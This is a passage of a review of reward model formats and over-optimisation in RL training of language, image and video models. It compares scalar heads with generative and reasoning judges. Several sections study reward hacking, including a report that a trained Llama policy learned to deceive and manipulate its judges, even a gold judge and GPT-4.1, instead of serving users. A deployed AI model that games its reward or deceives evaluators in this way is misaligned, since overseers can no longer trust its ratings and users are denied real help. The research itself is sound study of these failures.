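Their head starts with a learned list of numbers, the latent state. In each of several rounds, it compares this state with the hidden state of every token, gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, and uses the weighted result to update the latent state. A linear layer then turns the final latent state into one number. The language model can stay frozen, so that training adjusts only 3.4 to 3.7 million parameters. The head is trained with squared error on labels standardised to an average of zero and a standard deviation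 of one.

Su and Lease tested the head on six datasets for semantic similarity, translation quality and code quality, using four language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They compared it with written numbers, RAIL, RAFT and simpler heads. Compared with RAFT, which came second overall, the new head improved the Pearson correlation by 10.2% and reduced the typical error, measured as a share of each dataset's range, by 19.7%.

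This weakens the case that text is naturally the better format for language models. Adding distance to a text-based loss can beat a simple head, but a head that makes better use of the whole text can beat text scores with distance restored. The tasks also differ from judging on a short scale. Their targets are continuous, so RAIL and RAFT need either many samples or a grid of candidate numbers to estimate the average, which Su and Lease say takes a lot of computation. A judge with nine single-digit scores gives all nine probabilities in one pass. The head also doesn't write out any reasoning, and TRACT found that doing so helps a little.

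The difference in range between the two formats also has little effect on results from a fixed dataset. The RELISH head ends in a linear layer, so its output has no upper limit. A developer who chose it for its smaller error on existing texts would still have to bound that output before using it to train a policy with PPO.

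## Policies trained against scalar and generative reward models

The cleanest test of the score format would train two reward models from the same base model and ratings, one with a scalar head and one that writes its scores as digits. Researchers would then optimise the same policy against each and track both runs with a separate gold evaluator. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist.

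Aouad and colleagues measured gold scores for scalar heads on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured them only for judges that write verdicts, built on Qwen3 models of these sizes and larger. The two studies used different gold evaluators, tasks and optimisation methods, so their curves do not allow a direct comparison of scalar and generative reward models.

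Other researchers have trained policies against both formats and compared the results. In one small example, *SHE* (2025) trained a model to judge whether products match an online shopping search. Adding a scalar reward model to plain GRPO raised the macro F1 score, an accuracy measure that weights all categories equally, by 0.27 points, and adding a generative one raised it by 0.62. With about 13,000 test examples, an accuracy of 77%, roughly the level here, has a standard error of about 0.37 points, so the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

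### Verdict probabilities and win counts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues made a closer comparison to test ranking-based reward construction (RRC). They trained both kinds of reward model on HelpSteer3, a set of 40,500 comparisons with people's explanations of their choices. The scalar head learned only from the choices, while the generative judge also learned from the explanations. When both were built on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the judge clearly beat the scalar head on two benchmarks for picking the better of two answers.

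They then used each reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, in groups of eight answers. The usual way to get one number per answer from a pairwise judge is to use its verdict probability. The current policy writes a reference answer by always choosing the most probable token, the judge compares each sampled answer with it, and the reward is the judge's probability that the sampled answer is better.

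RRC counts wins instead. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group, and each answer earns 0.1 per win. In the other, the judge compares each answer with eight anchor answers that a fixed reference policy generated beforehand. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Reward | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
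|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Scalar head | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Verdict probability without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 37.5% | 41.3% |

The generative judge was clearly better than the scalar head at ranking, but policies trained against it led on AlpacaEval 2.0 by only 0.9 points with the 3B reward models and 2.6 points with the 8B ones. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the standard error of such a difference is about 2.4 points if the two results are independent, and neither lead is convincing. The policy trained against the 8B scalar head scored higher on three of the other four benchmarks, including mathematics (42.0% against 41.2%).

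Win counts helped much more. With the 8B judge, they raised the result from 35.8% to 41.3% using eight votes per comparison, and to 39.4% without voting. The order was similar with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and 3B reward models: 27.8% for the scalar head, 30.9% for the verdict probability after reasoning and 34.5% for wins against anchors.

Replacing the scalar head with the verdict probability changed the loss and the score's range, and one version also added reasoning. Both scores are continuous, although reasoning pushes most probabilities close to 0 or 1. The judge was also trained on the human explanations and saw a second answer in its prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score's format. The comparison between probabilities and win counts is better controlled, because the judge stays the same and only the conversion into a reward changes.

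None of these results measures over-optimisation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on 500 validation prompts. This estimates the highest quality that each reward can produce, but the results leave out any decline after that checkpoint.

### Why win counts may work better

Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain their results with two requirements for a reward. The first, order preservation, is that a better answer must get a higher reward. The second, margin awareness, is that differences in reward must be proportional to differences in quality. If q is an answer's true quality and

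r = b · q + d, with b > 0,

then GRPO calculates the same advantages from r as it would from q.

Verdict probabilities fail the second requirement when they collapse towards 0 or 1. In a related test, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a judge to reason about one answer at a time and then rate it. The judge gave 42.3% of answers a probability below 0.1 and 46.0% above 0.9, leaving 11.7% in between. A reward like this mostly shows whether an answer passed or failed, and a slight improvement can raise the reward as much as a large one.

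Win counts meet the second requirement less well than this explanation implies. If the judge's verdicts are consistent, the eight answers in a group always have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so their advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, however much the answers differ. Win counts retain some information about margins if the judge is inconsistent when comparing similar answers, because those answers' average numbers of wins are closer together. Majority voting removes much of this inconsistency, yet combining it with a step that resolves contradictory verdicts raised the win rate from 36.4% to 37.8% with the 3B judge and from 38.7% to 40.0% with the 8B judge. These gains are small, but they suggest that a reliable order matters more than accurate margins.

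The number of reference points, or anchors, may also explain the gain. Comparing answers with a single anchor allows only two possible scores, while eight anchors allow nine. Eight or 16 anchors brought substantial gains. Adding more brought smaller and smaller gains, and performance levelled off or dipped slightly at very large numbers such as 256.

Extra computation alone does not seem to be the cause. With the 3B judge, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the verdict-probability reward as many judge calls as RRC. Majority voting over these calls produced a win rate of 32.8%, and averaging their probabilities produced 30.1%, slightly below the 31.4% from a single call. This is a disappointing result for averaging over several chains of reasoning, which in theory should restore the detail that one chain loses. However, the calls apparently all used the same reference answer. Averaging the probabilities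 over eight different references would have shown whether the extra reference points were responsible.

The study also does not test a scalar head with ranked rewards. A scalar head can rank eight answers without extra calls, and a developer could replace its scores with the numbers 7 to 0 before training. If that policy improved as much as the RRC policies, the benefit would come mainly from evenly spaced rewards rather than generative judging. This approach would also use less compute. Ranking a group with a generative judge takes 28 calls within the group or 64 with eight anchors, and voting multiplies either number by eight. In the 8B experiments, training took 8.2 hours with the scalar head, 10.5 with verdict probabilities and between 10.6 and 15.2 with RRC.

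### Reward variance as a sign of hacking

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats in image generation and drew a stronger conclusion. Its policies are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. The generative reward model sees a prompt and two images, and answers whether the second image is better. The reward is the probability of "yes". The model also learns to explain its answer, but only after the "yes" or "no", so reasoning cannot make the probability collapse.

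Training uses ReFL, which needs the gradient of the reward as well as its value, whereas PPO and GRPO need only the value. ReFL calculates how small changes to the generator's weights would change the image, and how that would change the reward, then adjusts the weights to raise the reward.

Wu, Gao and colleagues trained an image generator against a reward model with a regression head and against a generative reward model, both with 2 billion parameters. Rewards from the generative model varied more during training and showed a better upward trend. The researchers interpret the higher variance as a sign of resistance to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They argue that varied scores mean the policy is still exploring, whereas a policy that has found such a flaw produces uniform images with uniformly high scores.

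That pattern is plausible, but variance can also be high during hacking and low without it. Suppose a generator has found a trick that works for half of its prompts. If those images score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. If the generator instead learned to draw every prompt well and scored 0.9 each time, the standard deviation would be zero.

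Variance also depends on the scale of the score. Doubling every output of a regression head quadruples the variance without changing which image scores higher, so comparing its variance with that of probabilities means little unless both rewards are on the same scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled their rewards for this reason. They found that when variance is high, policies learn both the proxy's mistakes and real improvements faster.

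The training loss could spread out the scores whether or not the policy was hacking the reward model. Wu, Gao and colleagues also built a version that rates one image at a time, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and a little cross-entropy. If the Bradley-Terry loss uses the probabilities directly, two scores can differ by at most 1, so the predicted preference never exceeds σ(1), or 73%. Even a pair scored 1 and 0 then has a loss of 0.31, and training keeps pushing preferred images towards 1 and rejected ones towards 0.

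Reward variance is also calculated from proxy rewards alone, so it cannot replace the standard comparison of proxy and gold rewards described in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

The best evidence for variance as an indicator of hacking comes from comparing generative reward models of different sizes. As size increased from 1 to 26 billion parameters, the variance late in training rose, and so did human ratings of the final images. For the image generator Seedream-3.0, the ratings rose from 74.9 to 84.8 out of 100. But the larger reward models also judged unfamiliar pairs of images more accurately (80.9% for the largest against 69.1% for the smallest), and that accuracy would raise the ratings even if variance had nothing to do with hacking.

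### What the human ratings add

Wu, Gao and colleagues compared scalar and generative reward models at 8 billion parameters, using two different image generators as policies. They based the comparison on people's ratings of how well the images matched their prompts, across 240 prompts.

| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Regression head | 70.8 | 80.7 |
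| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes", with reference images | 73.0 | 81.6 |

The regression head and the one-image version are the most closely matched pair in this literature. Both produce continuous scores without reasoning first, and the one-image version's main loss is the Bradley-Terry loss that such regression heads typically use. The one-image version differs in that its scores range from 0 to 1 instead of being unbounded, its prompt contains extra instructions, and its output layer comes from pretraining.

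The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" is a scalar head, so this experiment largely compares two scalar heads, one of them pretrained and followed by a sigmoid. The human ratings differ little between the two. FLUX.1-dev gained 3.8 points with the regression head and 4.6 with the generative version, while Seedream-3.0 gained 6.6 and 6.9. If all prompts count equally, changing a single prompt from complete failure to complete success adds 0.42 points, more than the 0.3-point difference for Seedream-3.0.

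Other changes had larger effects. Adding reference images raised the ratings by 1.4 and 0.6 points, and training the reward model on written explanations raised the Seedream-3.0 rating by another 2.0. Using the best two of 16 candidate images as references led to a rating of 83.6, compared with 80.6 for the worst two.

The sigmoid could still affect over-optimisation, because ReFL follows the slope of the reward. With z for the difference between the two logits and p for the probability of "yes", the slope is

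dp/dz = p (1 − p),

if other tokens have negligible probability. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. The push to make an image more extreme therefore weakens about 25-fold as its score approaches the top. A plain regression head has no such brake, but a developer could add one by passing its output through a sigmoid. This would separate the effect of the bound from that of the pretrained output layer.

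Wu, Gao and colleagues report human ratings only for finished policies. Ratings at intervals during training could have shown whether quality under the regression head peaked earlier or fell further. Their ratings also cover only whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for, so they would not show whether a generator had learned to satisfy the reward model with correct but ugly images.

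### Reasoning in text before a scalar score

A reward model can reason in words without writing its score as a token. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DeScore, a semi-scalar reward model, like CLoud, for generated video. An 8-billion-parameter model first writes an analysis of how well the video matches the prompt. The software then appends a special token, and a regression head turns that token's final hidden state into the score.

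Their case for a continuous output concerns how well the judge itself learns. If a judge writes 2 when the label is 4, reinforcement learning makes "2" less probable but gives no indication that the score should go up. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the preferred video's score up and the rejected video's score down, each with strength

1 − σ(score of the preferred video − score of the rejected one).

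The strength is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.05 if the preferred video already leads by 3 points, so training concentrates on pairs that are hard for the model. This is a good argument against training score tokens with exact-match rewards or cross-entropy. It is weaker against methods such as REAL and DIST²Loss, which account for the distance and direction between scores.

Their second argument is that when a judge writes its reasoning and score as one sequence, a single reward covers both. A bad score may come from a misleading analysis or from a wrong number after a sound analysis, and the update treats both errors the same way.

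They also argue that longer reasoning makes the updates noisier. Each token adds a random term to the update, with an average of zero given the tokens before it. The covariances between these terms are therefore zero, and the variance of their sum grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, T. The proof treats the advantage as independent of the tokens, although the advantage depends on what the judge wrote. It also omits the division by length in the GRPO formula that Wang, Li and colleagues use. That division would reduce both the noise and the useful part of the update, so what matters is their ratio, which the proof does not calculate.

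The table shows how often each version picked the video people preferred. The first test set resembles the training data, while the other two contain videos from different collections.

| Version | Similar videos | GenAI | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, no reasoning | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Scalar head after reasoning | 61.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| The same, with reasoning hidden at random in training | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
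| Generative judge | 68.3% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Full DeScore | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

The first two rows use the same loss, output layer and training settings and differ only in the reasoning, so the experiment separates the effect of reasoning from that of format, as CLoud's design allows. The 6.5-point gain on VideoGen-Bench, which has 26,500 pairs, is far too large to be chance.

Randomly hiding the written analysis forces the head to use the video as well. Otherwise, the head can rely entirely on the analysis and repeat its mistakes. Hiding the analysis might also make the reward harder to exploit, because a video that caused an error in the analysis would still have to cause one in the head's score, but nobody has tested this by training a policy.

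The other rows differ in several ways. The generative judge compares two videos in one prompt, writes its verdict as text, and was trained on additional data. It beats the simple scalar head by about ten points, but it also had a reinforcement learning stage, which the scalar head did not. Full DeScore also had such a stage, and it beats the generative judge by five to seven points. DeScore keeps the reasoning but judges each video separately and changes the loss and the score's range and granularity.

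All these figures are static accuracies. Wang, Li and colleagues trained policies only with DeScore, using one method based on GRPO and one based on DPO, and compared them only with the starting model, Wan-2.1-1.3B. On VBench, an automatic benchmark for generated video, the GRPO-based method raised the aesthetic score from 0.547 to 0.645 and image quality from 0.669 to 0.706. The DPO-based method gave slightly smaller gains on both.

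VBench is separate from the reward model, so these gains are useful evidence of final quality. However, DeScore's reward measures how faithfully a video follows its prompt, while the five reported VBench scores cover consistency, visual quality and movement. The results suggest that training did not damage these qualities, but they do not test whether the videos follow their prompts more faithfully. They also cannot show whether reasoning delays over-optimisation, because they include no comparison with a scalar or generative reward model and no measurements during training.

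### Reasoning distilled into a distribution of scores

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Alibaba for image generation, represents scores as tokens but omits the reasoning when the reward model is in use. A teacher with 27 billion parameters reasons about an image and then gives probabilities for scores from 1 to 5. A student with 9 billion parameters learns to predict these probabilities without writing any reasoning. The policy's reward is the student's expected score.

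Human annotators rate images in half-point steps for alignment with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The teacher learns from these ratings through reinforcement learning and direct losses. One part of the reward is for expected scores close to the human rating, and another is for the correct score gap between two images for the same prompt.

Jin, Cai and colleagues reject the Bradley-Terry loss that *Think, then Score* recommends, because it keeps rewarding a wider gap between two images' scores even when people rated the images only half a point apart. Their loss is smallest when the gap in scores matches the gap in ratings. The two teams disagree partly because their data differed, since DeScore's labels record only which video people preferred and so gave it no correct gap to learn.

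The student is trained to reduce the KL divergence of its probabilities from the teacher's. This could solve the problem of collapsed probabilities. The student is not given the reasoning, so its average loss is lowest when it predicts the average of the teacher's probabilities over all reasoning chains. For the judge described earlier, whose reasoning led to either 7.02 or 7.98, that average would give 7.5. If the student is trained on enough images to learn this average, one pass through it could replace many calls to the teacher.

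On held-out images, the distilled student picked the image that people rated higher in 88.6% of pairs, nearly matching the teacher's 89.6%. A 9-billion-parameter model trained to reason for itself reached 84.0% and used about 750 tokens per judgement, compared with one for the student.

Using the expected score instead of the written number also improved accuracy, but this experiment used the number as a reward for training the judge. The result is further evidence that coarse rewards slow learning, as in *REAL*, but it does not show how an image generator would respond to the two kinds of score.

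Jin, Cai and colleagues trained an image generator against the student for 10,000 steps, backpropagating the reward gradient through the generator as in ReFL. All four scores rose steadily on validation prompts, but these are proxy scores, which would also rise if the policy were exploiting the reward model.

The independent evidence is one blind human evaluation on 400 prompts, in which annotators compared images from the optimised generator with images from the starting model. The share of prompts on which they judged the optimised image better was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share on which they judged it worse. This is a large improvement, but the study does not include a policy trained on a scalar reward for comparison. Z-Reward differs from an ordinary scalar head in its loss, its range and its use of reasoning during training, but its score is still continuous.

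The evaluation also cannot rule out over-optimisation, because it compares only two points. In the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, the gold score stays above its starting level until the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If the image generator followed a similar curve, people could still strongly prefer its images to the starting model's long after their quality had peaked. Human comparisons at several points in the 10,000 steps would show whether that happened.

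## Policies trained against direct and reasoning judges

Two controlled studies from 2026 tracked gold scores while training policies against judges that give their verdicts in text. Both compared reasoning judges, which reason before giving a verdict, with direct judges, which do not. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, policies trained against direct judges over-optimised, while the gold scores of policies trained against reasoning judges kept rising. In the other, direct judges usually produced the better policies. Neither study includes a scalar head, so they don't show how text verdicts compare with scalar scores.

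### Whole-number scores and a reasoning gold judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design of Gao and colleagues to written scores. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning effort. It rated answers to a broad mix of instructions with whole numbers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these ratings. They avoided using a Qwen model as the gold judge because it might have favoured judges from its own family.

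The direct judges learned to write only the score, using cross-entropy. The reasoning judges started with distillation, in which they learned to write the gold judge's reasoning followed by its score. GRPO then trained them further with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ the trained judge's. If the gold score is 9, a judge that writes 7 earns 0.95 and one that writes 0 earns nothing. An output without a valid score earns −1.

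The two kinds of judge differ in training as well as reasoning, since only the reasoning judges were trained with an objective that depends on the size of the error. Liu and colleagues say the GRPO stage mainly improved formatting. After distillation, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the text never stopped, and GRPO cut this to less than 1%.

They used these judges to train three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and ran for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, which adds less detail when the judge reasons first. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

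Every policy trained against a direct judge over-optimised by the end of training. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger direct judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but neither the closed scale nor even the 14-billion-parameter judge prevented it. Coarse scores cannot be the cause, because using the expected score had removed the rounding. Adding a KL penalty made little difference. With the largest direct judge and the Llama policy, over-optimisation occurred at all four penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1.

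Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum proxy score, but their gold scores kept rising. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold scores eventually fell, though they peaked higher and then fell less than with the direct judge of the same size.

### High gold scores for bad answers

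The late jump in gold scores came from a strategy for deceiving the judge. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it consistently used this strategy instead of serving the user. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though its prompt already contained a rule to mark down manipulative answers, which the researchers had added after seeing such behaviour in preliminary experiments. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

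The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, although it started from a much weaker model. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on this benchmark, and the published analysis of deceptive answers focuses on the Llama policy. It is therefore less clear how much deception contributed to the Qwen policies' gold scores.

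Under the usual definition, these policies did not over-optimise, because proxy and gold scores rose together. The definition relies on the gold evaluator correctly judging the answers a policy ends up writing. A proxy that copied the gold judge perfectly would also have copied its mistakes, and training against that proxy would have rewarded a policy for exploiting them. The policies trained against reasoning judges may have scored so well with the gold judge partly because the reasoning judges had learned its errors along with its standards. The success with GPT-4.1 suggests that some of these errors are common to language-model judges.

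The gold curves therefore support only the claim that distilled reasoning judges were harder to exploit in ways the gold judge could recognise. No human raters took part, so it is unknown whether people would have preferred the resulting policies at any stage. The slow rise in the first several hundred steps may include real improvement, but the published example of a deceptive answer comes from step 1,100, and Liu and colleagues do not report when the deception began.

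### What the reasoning judges needed

To test which part of the reasoning judges' training mattered, Liu and colleagues skipped distillation in one experiment and trained the judges by GRPO alone, with the same squared-error reward. Policies trained against these judges over-optimised much like those trained against direct judges. A reward that accounts for the size of errors was therefore not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation, which partly answers the concern about the different training objectives. The study does not include a direct judge trained with squared error on its expected score, which would complete the comparison.

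In another experiment, the gold judge wrote a rubric, or list of points to check, for each instruction. A direct judge received these rubrics both in training and while scoring the policy, which gave it some information from the gold judge but not the gold judge's reasoning about each answer. The rubrics improved the direct judge's agreement with the gold judge, but the policies still over-optimised.

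The researchers also distilled reasoning of different lengths into 8-billion-parameter judges by changing the gold judge's effort setting. Judges that learned from low-effort reasoning wrote about 43 tokens before the score, those at medium effort about 200, and those at high effort about 980. Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high proxy scores sooner and over-optimised more severely. Policies trained with the medium-effort judge were stronger, though on average weaker than those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge had 125,000 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others, so reasoning length was not the only difference between the judges.

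The table shows these outcomes alongside each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 fixed examples. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B direct | 87.8 | Peak, then fall |
| 14B direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Peak, then fall |
| 4B reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Peak, then fall |
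| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Peak, then fall |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at low effort | 79.9 | Worse than at medium effort |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at medium effort | 86.0 | Between low and high effort |
| 4B reasoning, distilled at high effort | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B reasoning, distilled at high effort | 89.3 | Keep rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers does not predict whether policies trained against it will keep gaining. The 14B direct judge agreed with the gold judge more than the distilled 4B reasoning judge did, yet only the policies trained against the 4B judge kept gaining. At 4B, distillation raised agreement by less than one point but changed the shape of the gold curve. The original figures for the two 8B judges listed at 86.0 are identical to the second decimal place, so one may be a copying error, but this would not affect the 4B comparison.

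An ordinary reasoning model cannot replace a distilled judge. Policies trained against an untuned Qwen3-4B soon received higher scores from it, but their gold scores improved only a little.

The results were similar when judges compared two answers instead of scoring one. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges on pairwise verdicts and rewarded each answer from the Llama policy by its share of wins within its group. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold verdicts on 94.8% of test pairs and the direct judge on 90.0%. Gold scores again held up with the reasoning judge and fell sharply with the direct one. The policy trained against the reasoning judge again learned to deceive, and GPT-4.1 rated its answers to difficult technical prompts almost as highly as o3's. Training took about six times as long as it did with single-answer scores.

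### Verdicts on short stories

Raychev and colleagues found almost the reverse in creative writing. They used LitBench, a collection of pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, where the story with more votes counts as the better one. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to serve as the gold evaluator. It writes its verdict without reasoning, which saves computation, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

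The gold evaluator then labelled about 22,000 further pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers used these labels to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Direct judges learned the verdict with cross-entropy. Reasoning judges learned by GRPO, without example reasoning to imitate, and received a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The researchers added a bonus for judges that were right with the stories in both orders. However, the bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, so GRPO's normalisation cancelled it almost completely.

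The researchers trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with online DPO. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories and the judge compared them in both orders. The trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Training ran for about 460 steps, and every ten steps the researchers saved a sample of stories for the gold evaluator to compare with those from other stages and runs.

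They summarised these comparisons as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. It is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating 1 − rating 2) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges matched the gold labels more often than the direct judges at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained against the direct judge reached a higher peak gold score, shown as a positive gap in the table.

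| Policy | Judge | Gap in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average gap is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Raychev and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the recorded comparisons, so the intervals do not include variation from retraining each policy. Each judge has one training run per setting, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single interval.

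The clearest over-optimisation occurred when a 4B policy was trained against a 4B reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies also reached their peak gold rating sooner under this judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8B policy peaked at about step 130. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of policy size with scalar reward models. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

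From peak to end, policies trained against direct judges lost an average of 60 points, and those trained against reasoning judges lost 130. These drops are weaker evidence than the peaks. Gold ratings were noisy, with one run against an untrained judge changing by more than 100 points within ten steps, and the highest of 47 noisy ratings partly reflects chance. The four strongest runs with direct judges also peaked between steps 420 and 460, so the experiment may have ended before their gold scores fell.

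### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

The reversal between static accuracy and training results also appeared among judges with the same format. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of the 4B reasoning judge during its own training and trained a policy against each. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step judge produced a stronger policy than the 300-step judge. This shorter experiment has only one policy run per judge, so the order of two neighbouring checkpoints could easily be chance. Still, it removes the differences in format and loss that complicate the main comparison.

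Their explanation starts from what a wrong verdict does to DPO. Take a pair of stories, and let Δ be how much training has raised the log probability of the better story relative to the worse one. With the right verdict, the loss is −log σ(βΔ). With the wrong verdict, it is −log σ(−βΔ), and the difference between the two gradients is

β × (gradient of Δ).

The effect of an error therefore depends on how that pair moves the policy's weights. Suppose one judge gets 20% of pairs wrong at random, and another gets 15% wrong, always because it favours a dramatic opening. The first judge's errors push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out, while the second's all reinforce the same habit, so the more accurate judge may train the worse policy. Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the responses are swapped adds to the problem, because it removes some unreliable judgements but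 keeps errors that the judge makes in both orders. Raychev and colleagues offer this argument as a possible cause and did not measure the gradients.

Good static results on unfamiliar data don't guarantee either that a judge will hold up when a policy is trained against it. The test data were not written to score well with that judge. *Generative Reward Models* (Lile, Rafailov and others, 2024) found that judges trained on their own reasoning matched Bradley-Terry models on familiar data and beat them by 10% to 45% on unfamiliar data. That result alone would suggest that reasoning judges cope better as a policy drifts away from human-written stories.

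Static measures can still be useful when judges differ widely. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, using eight direct judges that had no special training. The reward was the rescaled probability that the judge assigned to "Yes" when prompted with whether the answer was correct. The gold evaluator was a program that compared the final number with the known answer, so fluent writing could not affect its score.

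The static measure was the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. With the smaller policy and a Qwen judge with an AUC of 0.74, the judge went from accepting 68% of held-out answers to accepting nearly 100%, while true accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a larger Qwen judge (AUC 0.89), acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and true accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and the eventual increase in wrong answers the judge accepted was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The combinations share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger.

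These findings are compatible with those of the two larger studies. If a judge often accepts wrong answers as right, a policy has many errors to exploit, and a static test can reveal them. Among judges with similar accuracy, the outcome may depend more on which mistakes they make and how easily a policy can trigger them. Larger judges worked better in all three studies, with one exception. In the story experiments, a 4B policy gained from larger direct judges up to 14B, the largest tested, but the 8B reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14B one.

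### How far to trust the story ratings

The advantage of direct judges in the story experiments depends on one gold evaluator. As a check, Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the two kinds of policy at their gold peaks. It preferred the story from the policy trained against a direct judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (95% interval 42% to 63%). Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

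This check does suggest that the gold evaluator exaggerated the difference. The gaps in the gold evaluator's ratings were 135 and 269 Elo points in the two settings checked, equivalent to winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. If Qwen3-235B had picked winners at the same rates, the policies trained against direct judges should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons. They won only 42, which is far fewer, even though 60 is only a rough expectation because the rating gaps come from a model fitted to many indirect comparisons.

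The stories give another reason for doubt. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line, and duplicated lines were more common than in the stories from the reasoning judge's policy. The gold evaluator compares only two stories at a time, so it could not detect a pattern that would be obvious to anyone reading the whole collection. As in the study by Liu and colleagues, a high gold score was compatible with a serious fault, though here the policies with the higher gold scores were trained against direct judges.

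Raychev and colleagues are cautious about their results. The gold evaluator learned from votes on human-written stories, and its 79% agreement with those votes may not hold for stories that a policy has optimised. Tests of the gold evaluator, the judges and the policies all used the same 1,000 records. Most importantly, the gold evaluator is itself a direct Qwen3 judge. On unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. If direct judges of different sizes share such preferences, a policy trained against one would score well with the gold evaluator for reasons unrelated to quality. The researchers propose comparing the gold evaluator with its original, untuned model on stories from early and late in training, but they have not yet done so.

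### Why the results differ

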